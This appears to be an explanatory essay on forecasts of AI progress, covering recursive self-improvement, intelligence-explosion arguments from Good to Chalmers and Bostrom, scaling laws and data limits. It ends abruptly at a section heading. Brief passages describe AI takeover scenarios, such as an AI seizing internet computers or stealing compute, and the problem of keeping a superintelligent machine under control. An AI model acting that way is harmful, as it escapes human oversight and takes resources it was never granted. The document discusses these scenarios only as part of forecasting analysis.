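# The singularity forecast: recursive self-improvement, scaling laws and the limits of training data

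## Two forecasts of AI progress and the terms they use

Most forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) take one of two views. In the runaway view, which the mathematician I. J. Good put in its classic form in 1965, machines able to design better machines do so, those machines design still better ones, and ability rises far beyond the human level at a growing pace. In the scaling-law view, progress continues as developers spend more on computing power, larger models and more data, but each further gain costs more than the last. Some researchers add the data-limit claim, that more spending will bring little or no progress once developers have used up the text that people have written.

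The two forecasts are partly about different things, although in popular argument they usually appear as direct opposites. The runaway view is about who does the research, while the scaling-law view is about what a given amount of computing power and data will yield. Readers need some knowledge of how developers make a model to see where the two views disagree.

### How developers make a language model

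Most of the argument concerns large language models, programs that learn from a huge body of text to predict how a text continues. A model reads and predicts tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. It contains a neural network, made of simple calculating units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. A model's size is roughly its number of weights.

The first stage of training is pretraining. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the procedure. The developer starts with random weights and takes a sequence of real text. The model assigns a probability to each token, given the tokens before it. The training program computes how badly the model predicted the sequence, then adjusts the weights to make that sequence more likely. The program repeats this process on more text, and developers hope that the regularities the model learns will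 help it predict text it wasn't trained on. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a team including over 100 independent experts published in February 2026, pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

The loss measures a model's error in predicting the next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct token, averaged over every token in the test. A probability of one half contributes about 0.69 to the average, one in a hundred contributes about 4.6, and certainty of the right token contributes zero, so a lower loss is better.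 No model can reach zero loss on ordinary text, because a phrase like "I really like" has many reasonable endings. Researchers measure pretraining loss on text that the model did not see in training, and often report it as log-perplexity.

Loss measures how well a model predicts, and Raschka notes that it does not measure success at a task. A forecast of loss is therefore not automatically a forecast of task success. Loss is still worth tracking. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

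Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but is not specifically trained to be useful. Post-training then adjusts its behaviour. Methods include further training on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, these are scored, and the training program adjusts the weights to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from human judges or, for mathematics and programming, from a verifier, such as a software test that the code either passes or fails. Raschka describes pretraining as giving the model knowledge and post-training as letting it access that knowledge.

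Pretraining needs text, and people have so far had to write most of it. Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a way to tell good answers from bad ones, while the model generates the attempts. A shortage of human-written text therefore affects pretraining directly and reinforcement learning only indirectly.

Both stages need compute, the amount of calculation that developers use. In pretraining, compute determines how large a model they can train and on how much text. Reinforcement learning uses it for the model's attempts and for the adjustments that follow. "Reasoning" models also need more compute after training, because they work through intermediate steps before they answer, and longer working means more calculation per question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes post-training as only moderately compute-intensive. However, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues,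 2026), a study mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, finds that the later stages have started to match and even overtake pretraining in compute use. Forecasts based on pretraining alone may therefore now cover only about half of the process.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If a new training method reaches the same loss with half the compute, it has the same effect as doubling the developer's chips. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. The runaway view depends heavily on those gains, because finding better methods is research, which AI might do.

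### Four terms and a test

People use the terms of the runaway view loosely. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that participants used "intelligence explosion", "takeoff", "singularity" and "recursive improvement" largely interchangeably. This does little harm in conversation, but in an argument it lets people present evidence for one thing as evidence for another. Readers can distinguish the terms by asking whether each one names a mechanism, an outcome or a property of an equation.

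Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which are then better at building the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run just as well through a research organisation made up of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers. The word "self" is therefore misleading, because it suggests a lone program rewriting its own code. Genewein and colleagues add two routes that need not run through code: AI systems can produce data and tools from which later systems learn, and groups of AI agents can divide up their work and put the savings into further growth.

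Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" very inclusively. He counts cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon stop. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, are stricter. They require the improvement to reach the machinery that produces further improvements, because an agent can get better at its tasks without getting better at improving agents. The runaway view ultimately depends on improvement in this strict sense, but Ord's usage is more useful for comparing forecasts because it does not settle by definition how far the process will go.

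An intelligence explosion is the outcome in which the self-improvement loop makes capability rise at an accelerating rate. Field and colleagues read their participants a definition in which each AI develops a more advanced one "faster and better than the last time", until the process sustains itself without human intervention. This definition combines acceleration with full automation, although either could occur without the other. Progress could accelerate while people still take part in every round, and a fully automatic loop could improve capability slowly.

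"Technological singularity" also names an outcome, but far more loosely. It means a future point at which machine intelligence makes events change too fast to foresee. One of the researchers in the interviews likened it to an event horizon, the boundary around a black hole past which an outsider sees nothing. The singularity is hard to measure because its definition depends as much on what an observer can foresee as on what the machines do. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) arranges the terms as a causal chain, with RSI as the mechanism, the intelligence explosion as the process it drives and the singularity as the hypothesised end state.

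A growth model has a mathematical singularity if its equation makes a quantity become infinite at a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects this to happen to a real machine. People usually believe that the model stops matching reality before then. A singularity in a forecaster's model is therefore not a prediction of infinite intelligence. Growth can also be very fast without a singularity, so the absence of one is not reassuring. The confusion persists partly because, as Genewein and colleagues note, writers commonly use "the Singularity" for any rapid takeoff, including kinds of growth without a mathematical singularity.

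### Three cases

In the first case, an AI writes most of the code for its successor, while engineers set the goals, choose the experiments and decide what to keep. This is RSI on Ord's definition if the successor is better and helps more with the next round. It probably isn't on the stricter definition, because the people who propose and select the changes are a large part of the process that produces improvements, and nothing has improved them. On either definition, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that more participation by AI does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process, and that a better component may not make a better researcher. Someone who knows only that AI writes the code cannot tell whether progress has sped up or will keep speeding up.

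The loop could also speed up progress substantially and then level off. Suppose each new generation used to take 24 months, but with AI doing much of the research, the next one and every one after it take 12, with gains of the same size as before. This is RSI without an intelligence explosion, and Ord's definition explicitly covers it. It could easily happen if AI made the thinking and coding much quicker while experiments took as long as ever to run. A decade of progress would then take five years, but the pace would be steady again. During the changeover, this case is hard to distinguish from the start of an intelligence explosion, because a measurement showing that progress accelerated over the past year fits a single step up as well as it fits continuing acceleration.

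In the third case the generations take 12 months, then 6, then 3, and keep shortening, again with gains of at least the same size. This is an intelligence explosion, and many people would also call it a technological singularity once events moved too fast for anyone to foresee. If the halving went on forever, there would also be a mathematical singularity, because infinitely many generations would fit inside 24 months and capability would become infinite at the end of them. If no generation could ever take less than a week, capability might still accelerate, because each generation could bring a larger gain than the last, but Ord shows that it would not become infinite on any date.

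### What each position asserts

The runaway view is a forecast of the third case. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the chain its supporters expect: AI systems do research that trains smarter models, which then do more research and train still smarter ones. For this to run away, AI has to take over enough of the research that human effort no longer limits the pace, and each round of improvement has to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one. The loop has to keep producing gains for a long time, though the view does not require infinite growth or a program that edits itself. Sceptics reply that ideas about AI eventually have to be tested in experiments that use a great deal of compute, so even an unlimited supply of clever researchers would end up waiting for chips.

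On the scaling-law view, AI improves by predictable, diminishing steps as compute, model size and data grow. Each tenfold increase in these resources lowers the model's loss by less than the one before, but the relationship has no point at which improvement stops. Progress is limited by how long developers can keep finding ten times as much of everything. Lower loss also doesn't translate directly into useful ability. Genewein and colleagues think that exponential growth in effective compute might bring anything from linear to exponential growth in capability. So a person can fully accept diminishing returns and still expect fast progress, if investment grows quickly enough or if small reductions in loss turn out to bring large gains in ability.

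The data-limit claim adds to the scaling-law view the premise that usable human-written text will run out and that nothing adequate will replace it. The conclusion is that progress will stop or slow sharply. The premise cannot come from a scaling law, which relates loss to the amount of data but does not show how much text exists or what else could be used. A person can also accept one part of the premise without the other. Genewein and colleagues regard it as undeniable that model sizes are growing faster than the supply of new text worth training on. They leave open whether this will matter much, because developers may be able to use simulations, reinforcement learning and synthetic data (training data that a model produces).

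The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers all three positions possible for the years to 2030. Progress might slow or level off for lack of data or energy, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. These possibilities can also combine. For example, a model that writes good training data for its successor eases the shortage of human text and also creates a loop of self-improvement.

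## Origins of the runaway forecast before deep learning

People first made the runaway forecast about machines that did not yet exist and that they expected to be quite unlike today's. The main texts date from the late 1950s to about 2007, before deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data) came to dominate AI research in the 2010s. Forecasters agreed that progress would accelerate but disagreed about the cause. Some pointed to machines that design machines, some to cheaper hardware, and some to a trend running through all of technology. The proposed cause determines what evidence is relevant. For example, a fall in chip prices supports a forecast based on hardware but does little to support one based on machine design.

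### A machine that designs machines

The word "singularity" entered the subject through a remark about technology in general. In an obituary of his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, drafted in December 1957 and published in 1958, Stanislaw Ulam (1957) recalled a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Ulam describes the conversation in one sentence. He gives no date or cause and does not mention intelligent machines. Von Neumann's 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?* was also about industry as a whole. He thought industry was running out of new territory to expand into, which had always been its margin of safety. He is a source for the word and for the sense of acceleration, but hardly for the runaway forecast.

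In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, suggested that runaway progress could begin when a machine designed a better one. He imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spending many times as much on one with that of a baby, and a little more on "the baby Newton". They would educate this machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would then develop "explosively", meaning far faster than it ever had. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He thought machine intelligence probably had no ceiling, but admitted that it might have one, which would leave people with machines that searched, translated and wrote uninspired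 poetry.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), the paper that made the idea famous, grew out of talks Good gave in October 1962 and January 1963. Most of its fifty-odd pages discuss how a brain or an artificial network might store and recall meanings, and only a few sentences cover the intelligence explosion. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that would far surpass any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, he argued, it could design better machines. The argument relies only on machine design, so once the first such machine exists, no trend in hardware or history has to continue.

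Good's evidence was thin, and he called the work speculative. He relied on judgement and a few rough engineering figures: about five billion neurons in the human cortex, computer pulses perhaps a million times faster than the brain's, and ten dollars for each artificial neuron. One critic had said on television that building a machine as intelligent as a man was pointless, because people could make human brains more easily in the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could "fairly probably" build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost, but he offered no calculation for the doubling. He concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist within the twentieth century, and he introduced this and his other conclusions as mainly his own opinions.

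Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". On his argument, the explosion would follow whether or not the machine was docile. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building the machine early, but he also listed the possibility that people would become redundant. A few years later, in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) proposed an association for dealing with the dangers. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge saw no hope of meeting Good's condition. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

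### Hardware as the clock

Good's argument does not determine when the first ultraintelligent machine will arrive. Several later authors tried to estimate the date from the falling price of computing.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects about a million edges and movements, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS. Moravec then plotted the computing power that $1,000 had bought since 1900. The doubling time had shrunk from two years after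 the Second World War to 18 months in the 1980s and about 12 months in the late 1990s. At that rate, cheap machines would reach 100 million MIPS in the 2020s.

Moravec also had evidence that AI ability depends on computing power. In computer vision, 1 MIPS was enough to track a white line, 10 to follow complex grey patches and 100 to follow a road. This resembles the later scaling-law view because it ties ability to compute quantitatively, though Moravec had a list of examples where later researchers fitted formulas. In an exchange with Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether the power of the typical researcher's computer determines how fast AI advances. If it does, a laboratory could speed up AI greatly by firing most of its researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. Few people would expect that to work, which suggests that progress is limited by ideas as well as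 hardware.

Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of inductive inference, had already combined Good's loop with the falling price of hardware. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) started from the observation that the cost of computing halved about every four years, which he credited to human computer scientists. He reasoned that once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the cost would halve every two years, and the cheaper computers would allow for still more artificial researchers. In his equations this process reaches an "infinity point", but he took this to mean that the equations would break down before then. He limited his forecast to a research community a hundred times as capable as the human one.

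Solomonoff's date for the infinity point depended on two estimates, the cost of hardware and the time needed to develop a general theory of problem solving. He guessed that by about 2025, $100 million would buy 10,000 machines with the power of a human brain, enough to match the world's computer scientists. If $10 million a year were spent from then on, the infinity point would follow about 11 years later. But the machines would also need the general theory, which he thought might take one to 50 years, most likely two to 25. He also had no working example of the self-improvement loop. An early program called the General Problem Solver had failed to improve its own methods, and a later one, Eurisko, had failed to devise good rules for itself.

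Vinge took his date from the hardware trend too. He saw several routes to superhuman intelligence, including computers, networks that "wake up" and close links between people and machines, and most of them depended on faster hardware. The superhuman intelligence would then drive the acceleration, because it could create still more intelligent successors in ever shorter times. He supported this mainly with an analogy. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, whereas people can try things out in their heads thousands of times faster, and he thought a superhuman mind would be a further jump of that kind. For about thirty years, enthusiasts had been promising human-level AI within the next thirty, so Vinge gave specific dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

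Unusually for this literature, he also described what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Hardware performance would start to level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the design of ever more complex chips. Performance did not level off. Single processors stopped getting much faster around 2005, but manufacturers put more of them side by side, and computing continued to get cheaper.

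### A trend through all of technology

The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) traced the cause further back, arguing in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that technological progress has long been exponential, although people expect it to continue at the pace they are used to. His best evidence came from computing. In *The future of accelerating intelligence*, Kurzweil (2002) plotted 49 famous computing devices from the previous century and found that exponential growth had continued across five successive technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, described only the fifth.

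Kurzweil's mechanism is also a loop, but one that began much earlier than Good's. In his entry for Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he pointed out that engineers designed the first computers on paper, whereas computers now work out many details of their successors. In his account, AI will speed up this existing loop. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, presents a model in which knowledge and computing speed reinforce each other and grow exponentially. He added that in his data the growth rate was itself growing exponentially. Such growth is extremely fast, but Ord shows that it remains finite on every date. Despite his book's title, Kurzweil doubted that progress would reach a mathematical singularity.

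*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, reports Kurzweil's prediction that AI will do everything a person can do by 2029, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with it. According to the same account, he treats his law as proof that this is inevitable. The 49 devices are far too little evidence for that. They show that each past technology had a successor, which doesn't guarantee that the next one will, and the data on them measure computing rather than intelligence.

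### Seed AI and the three schools

In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, again treated machine design as the cause of the runaway. He used the term "seed AI" for a human-written program designed to understand, rewrite and improve itself. Ord credits the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to Yudkowsky's 2001 work.

A seed AI could in principle improve very quickly. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) described one that could rewrite its own software, or buy or steal time on other computers, without waiting for new chip factories. He used the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, to illustrate why delays matter. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, but the reactor's output doubled only every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons came from slow decays.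 If the immediate neutrons alone had been enough to reach that average, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky's evidence about AI came partly from human evolution, not from the reactor. Evolution did not need exponentially more time for each gain in intelligence. People also could not use their discoveries to give themselves faster neurons or larger brains, whereas an AI could improve its own equivalents. He gave no date for an intelligence explosion and listed its timing among the things people probably cannot know.

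By then "the Singularity" covered most of these ideas at once. Yudkowsky (2007) had separated them into three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a strong one:

- **Accelerating change**, with Kurzweil as its best-known advocate, holds that technological change feeds on itself. The strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive.
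- **The event horizon**, Vinge's school, holds that smarter minds will make the future much stranger than most science fiction. The strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all, because knowing what a smarter mind would do requires being at least as smart.
- **The intelligence explosion**, the school of Good and Yudkowsky, holds that smarter minds can make minds smarter still. The strong claim is that each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, so intelligence surges far past the human level before it meets physical limits.

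The three core claims are compatible, but the strong ones conflict. A forecaster who extends Moore's Law to 2099, well past the arrival of AI that is smarter than people, assumes that prediction still works after that arrival, which contradicts the event-horizon school. The forecaster also assumes that chips will keep improving at the old pace when much faster minds are designing them, which contradicts the intelligence-explosion school. Kurzweil's timetable has the second problem. If AI could do everything that people can do in 2029, then on Good's reasoning it should have pushed progress above the projected curve long before 2045.

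The early forecasters fit these schools less neatly. Vinge based his date for the singularity on a trend, expected machines to create smarter machines, and wrote that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future". These views are consistent because he extended the trend only up to the point where he thought prediction would fail.

### How the dated forecasts fared

| Forecast | Driver of the acceleration | Date | By December 2026 |
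|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962 | Machines designing machines | 1978 | Missed |
| Good, 1965 | Machines designing machines | More probably than not within the twentieth century | Missed |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | Artificial researchers making computing cheaper | About 2036, if the theory is ready | Open |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence, which better hardware makes possible | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
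| Moravec, 1998 | Cheaper and faster hardware | 2020s, for the hardware | Roughly met |
| Kurzweil, as *Machines of Loving Grace* reports | A long trend in all technology | 2029 for human-level AI, 2045 for the Singularity | Open |

Good kept revising his forecast date. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original sources, found that in 1959 Good expected a useful artificial brain in 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, or roughly between 1972 and 1989. By 1970 he expected the ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. Other computer scientists were mostly more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 of them, only 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50.

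Muehlhauser also casts doubt on the most dramatic forecast of the period. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, which would then teach itself to genius level within months. Minsky denied having said it, and another researcher the reporter had interviewed said many of the article's quotations were made up or out of context.

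Moravec also moved his forecast to a later date. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that in 1974 he expected enough computing power within about ten years, if someone funded a project on the scale of the Apollo moon landings. By the end of the 1970s he was allowing 20 years, and by the mid-1980s his date was 2020 or 2030. He explained that he had raised his estimate of the brain's computing power from one trillion operations a second to ten trillion (later 100 trillion), and that he had given up on a giant project and was waiting for computing power to become cheap.

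That last hardware forecast was a good one. In the early 2020s, graphics cards costing one or two thousand dollars reached roughly 100 trillion operations a second, at least for the simple parallel arithmetic that neural networks use. But owning such a card is not enough to have a human-level machine. Moravec was right about the price of computing, but his inference from computing power to intelligence was weak.

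The missed dates are only partial evidence against the runaway view. Good claimed that an ultraintelligent machine would exist by a certain time and that such a machine would set off an intelligence explosion. The first claim was wrong, so the second was never tested. The missed dates are a reason to distrust forecasts that rest mainly on an expert's judgement. Agreement between forecasters is not very reassuring either, because Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in one large collection came from three groups, including a tight-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s.

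### Why training data hardly figures

These forecasters mostly expected the hard part to be a theory, a design or enough computing power. None of their forecasts included a limit set by the supply of human text.

Good came closest to describing modern AI. He expected a very large artificial neural network, highly skilled in language, that would learn from experience through positive and negative reinforcement. However, he imagined a teacher instructing it like a pupil. He estimated that a person can learn at most ten million statements in a lifetime, and that computers could already store that many without much difficulty. He was impressed by the brain's ability to recall the right one. His figures gave no reason to worry about running out of training material.

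Solomonoff expected researchers to find a general theory of problem solving first. A machine would then learn English as a child does, starting with very simple sentences, until it could read almost anything. The world's electronic databases would then let its abilities grow very rapidly. Developers of language models instead started with the text, without a general theory.

Moravec foresaw that large computers would process "large training sets" and that manufacturers would copy the results into many cheaper robots. He also told Hanson that intelligence requires terabytes of accumulated knowledge. But he plotted only the growth of computing power, and assumed the knowledge would accumulate once the machines were fast enough.

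Seed AI is the idea furthest from the claim that training data limits progress, because it involves a program improving. LessWrong Wiki's *Intelligence explosion* describes a typical scenario in which an AI takes over computers on the internet, uses them to invent molecular manufacturing and then turns a large section of bedrock into a supercomputer. The AI needs more computing power at every step, but no additional human writing.

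Unlike a seed AI, a language model cannot improve its reasoning just by editing its own source code, because most of its ability is in its weights, which no programmer wrote. It can still help to find a better training method or produce better training data. That is machine design in Good's sense, so his central idea applies to systems he did not foresee. Yudkowsky's idea of how fast this could happen applies less easily, because even if a model finds a better way to pretrain its successor, the training run still takes weeks or months.

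## The argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

Good made his argument in three sentences, and most later defences of the runaway view build on them. In numbered steps, including the assumptions he left unstated, it is this:

1. A machine can surpass every person at all intellectual work.
2. Designing machines is intellectual work.
3. So that machine can design a better machine than people can, and therefore a better one than itself.
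4. The step repeats, with each new machine designing a better one in turn.
5. The gains do not shrink too fast from one machine to the next.

If all five premises are true, machines will become far more intelligent than people. Good stated only the first three. He went directly from the claim that the machine could design better machines to the conclusion that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and said almost nothing about whether the later gains would continue.

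Even the third step has a gap. People built the first ultraintelligent machine, so a better designer should be able to build a better one. But Good compared the machine with "any man however clever", one man at a time. Thousands of engineers design a modern processor, and a machine that outperforms each of them might not outperform all of them working together. The usual answer is that the machine's owners can run many copies of it. That is probably right, but the argument then depends on how much research the extra copies would add.

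Some arithmetic shows why the last two steps matter most. Suppose each machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer. After 49 generations, the newest machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first designer. Suppose instead that the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. The step still repeats forever, but no machine gets more than about 21% above the starting point. If the gains shrink more slowly, from 10% to 5% to 3.3% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence grows without limit, but a hundredfold increase takes about 60 billion billion generations. The first four steps are true in all three cases, but only the first case looks like an explosion.

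A teacher at a talk in Berkeley made the same point with a parody, which the philosopher David Chalmers retells in *The Singularity: A Reply*. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Hardly anyone believes this. A teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and the pupils' brains set a limit in any case. Defenders of Good's argument can reasonably reply that AI designers, unlike teachers, can enlarge the brain they are working on, but they need evidence for that claim.

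### Chalmers and the proportionality thesis

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) restates Good's argument so that opponents have to choose which part to reject. He defines "AI" as a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" as one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" as one that is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades after that, and AI++ within further decades. He judges intelligence by behaviour alone, so the argument does not depend on whether the machines are conscious.

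For the first premise, Chalmers relies mainly on the idea that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate closely. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who do have foresight, should be able to do it faster. Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out a weakness in this argument. Only intelligent beings can ask how hard it was for intelligence to evolve, so they will always find that it did evolve, however unlikely that was. Chalmers accepted that this raised enough doubt to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

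The premise that AI+ will follow AI depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because parents cannot refine the method until they get geniuses. Simulating a brain isn't obviously extendible either, since a more accurate simulation is only a more accurate copy. Machine learning is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer. Modern language models come from machine learning, which makes this premise fairly secure. The premise also does not require self-improvement, so a supporter of the scaling-law view could expect people to reach AI+ by using more compute and data.

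The step from AI+ to AI++ introduces the self-improvement loop. Chalmers calls the first AI+ AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and uses δ for the difference in intelligence between them. He argues that each machine in the series will create another that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ, and that enough such steps lead to AI++. He supports this with the proportionality thesis, according to which a system that is more intelligent by some proportion is better at designing intelligent systems by at least that proportion. This thesis combines Good's two unstated assumptions.

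The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases would reach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series, because every step must be at least δ. That is correct, but it leaves open whether there will be such steps. Chalmers agrees that the proportionality thesis is the key issue, and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 articles written in response to his had concentrated on it.

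The thesis needs to hold only for some kind of AI system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++. Intelligence also need not be a single thing, because Chalmers shows that the argument works for any ability that grows when a system uses it to build successors, such as programming. An explosion in programming ability would matter to most people only if other abilities rose with it. For example, skill at programming might bring skill at science but not at making peace. Chalmers suspects that enough abilities are connected for the explosion to matter, and adds that a system poor at something might still be able to design another that is good at it.

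A harder problem is the choice of scale. Chalmers concedes that if the thesis is true on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly be false on another, such as the logarithm of the first. On a logarithmic scale, 10, 100 and 1,000 become 1, 2 and 3, so growth by a constant factor becomes growth by a constant amount. He answers that the measure must fit people's ordinary sense of intelligence. That excludes absurd scales but leaves a lot of room for argument, and several of the later disputes are partly about scale.

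Chalmers adds that all this holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. It may be a circumstance, such as a war or a shortage of resources, or a motive. People might decide not to build AI+, governments might forbid it, or AI+ systems might not want successors. Chalmers thinks motives are the most likely obstacle. When he discussed prevention with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they thought the United States would not try it, because a foreign power would then build AI+ first.

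In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky asks how fast a system could improve if it were trying to and nobody interfered. He sets aside obstacles such as regulation to avoid a circular argument. In that argument, one person says an explosion doesn't matter because regulators would stop it, and when someone doubts the regulators, replies that an explosion is impossible anyway.

### Returns on reinvested intelligence

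Yudkowsky treats the proportionality thesis as a question about investment. A system spends intellectual work on making itself better at intellectual work, and the question is how large the return is. He describes three possibilities:

- **Fizzle.** Each gain requires exponentially more work than the last. Even millions of machines as clever as John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than one, and companies would find it cheaper to employ people.
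- **Combustion.** Returns are just high enough to sustain growth, as they have been in the world economy. AI gradually raises the growth rate, and no single system makes much difference.
- **Explosion.** Returns are high and arrive quickly, as Yudkowsky expects of a seed AI.

The historical evidence does not favour any one of these overall. Exponentially more computing power gives a fixed chess program only a linear rise in its rating. But chess programs also got better. By Yudkowsky's figures, Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, was rated about 2,700 and used 11.8 billion operations per second, while a later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with 2.4 billion. Chip manufacturers' research spending grew exponentially, and chip speeds grew exponentially at a faster rate. The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, but Yudkowsky doubts that the world changed more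 between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970.

He concludes that such a list reveals no general law of returns. The conclusion people reach depends mostly on which example they choose as most like AI. He would prefer a model of the causes, such as one of how chess programs improve with both computing power and programmers' time.

Yudkowsky's case for high returns relies heavily on human evolution. Natural selection is a search process that does not become more intelligent as it goes along. If each improvement in intelligence were exponentially harder to find than the last, the later stages of human evolution should have taken far longer than the earlier ones. But the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from the ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. People also have only about four times as much cortex as chimpanzees, yet in many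 important respects get much more than four times the results. He infers that if a search of constant ability did not slow down, a search that became more intelligent with every success should speed up.

This argument does support the fifth step, and Good offered nothing like it, but it is weaker than it looks. Evolutionary time is only a rough measure of selection pressure, and Yudkowsky himself calls his short version "incredibly oversimplified". Something easy for evolution may be hard for engineers, and vice versa. The observer selection problem that Shulman and Bostrom raised also applies, because only a lineage in which progress continued would produce anyone to study it. And even if intelligence did not get harder to improve between apes and people, it might do so above the human level.

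Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) puts the same question as a ratio. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, sets it out as follows:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. If recalcitrance stays constant and a system's design effort is proportional to its intelligence, its intelligence grows exponentially, though perhaps quite slowly. To get an explosion, Bostrom supposes that doubling a system's intelligence halves the effort needed to gain each further unit. In his model, intelligence then becomes infinite after 18 months.

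Bostrom's evidence for falling recalcitrance is roughly the history of computing. If a constant amount of human effort has doubled the capability of computers every 18 months, then going from 2 units to 4 takes no more effort than going from 1 to 2, although it adds twice as much. Thorstad objects that the effort was not constant, because the research needed for each doubling of chip capacity rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He also denies that intelligence keeps pace with hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

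The first of these objections is weaker than Thorstad suggests, because Bostrom defines recalcitrance as effort per unit, not effort per doubling. The later doublings took eighteen times as much effort but added so many more transistors that the effort per transistor still fell steeply. Thorstad's second objection is stronger. If a doubling of hardware adds only a fixed amount of intelligence, then each unit of intelligence has become harder to gain, and the history Bostrom cites is evidence against his claim. The dispute therefore depends on how intelligence is measured, and neither of them has an agreed scale.

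### One machine or a whole economy

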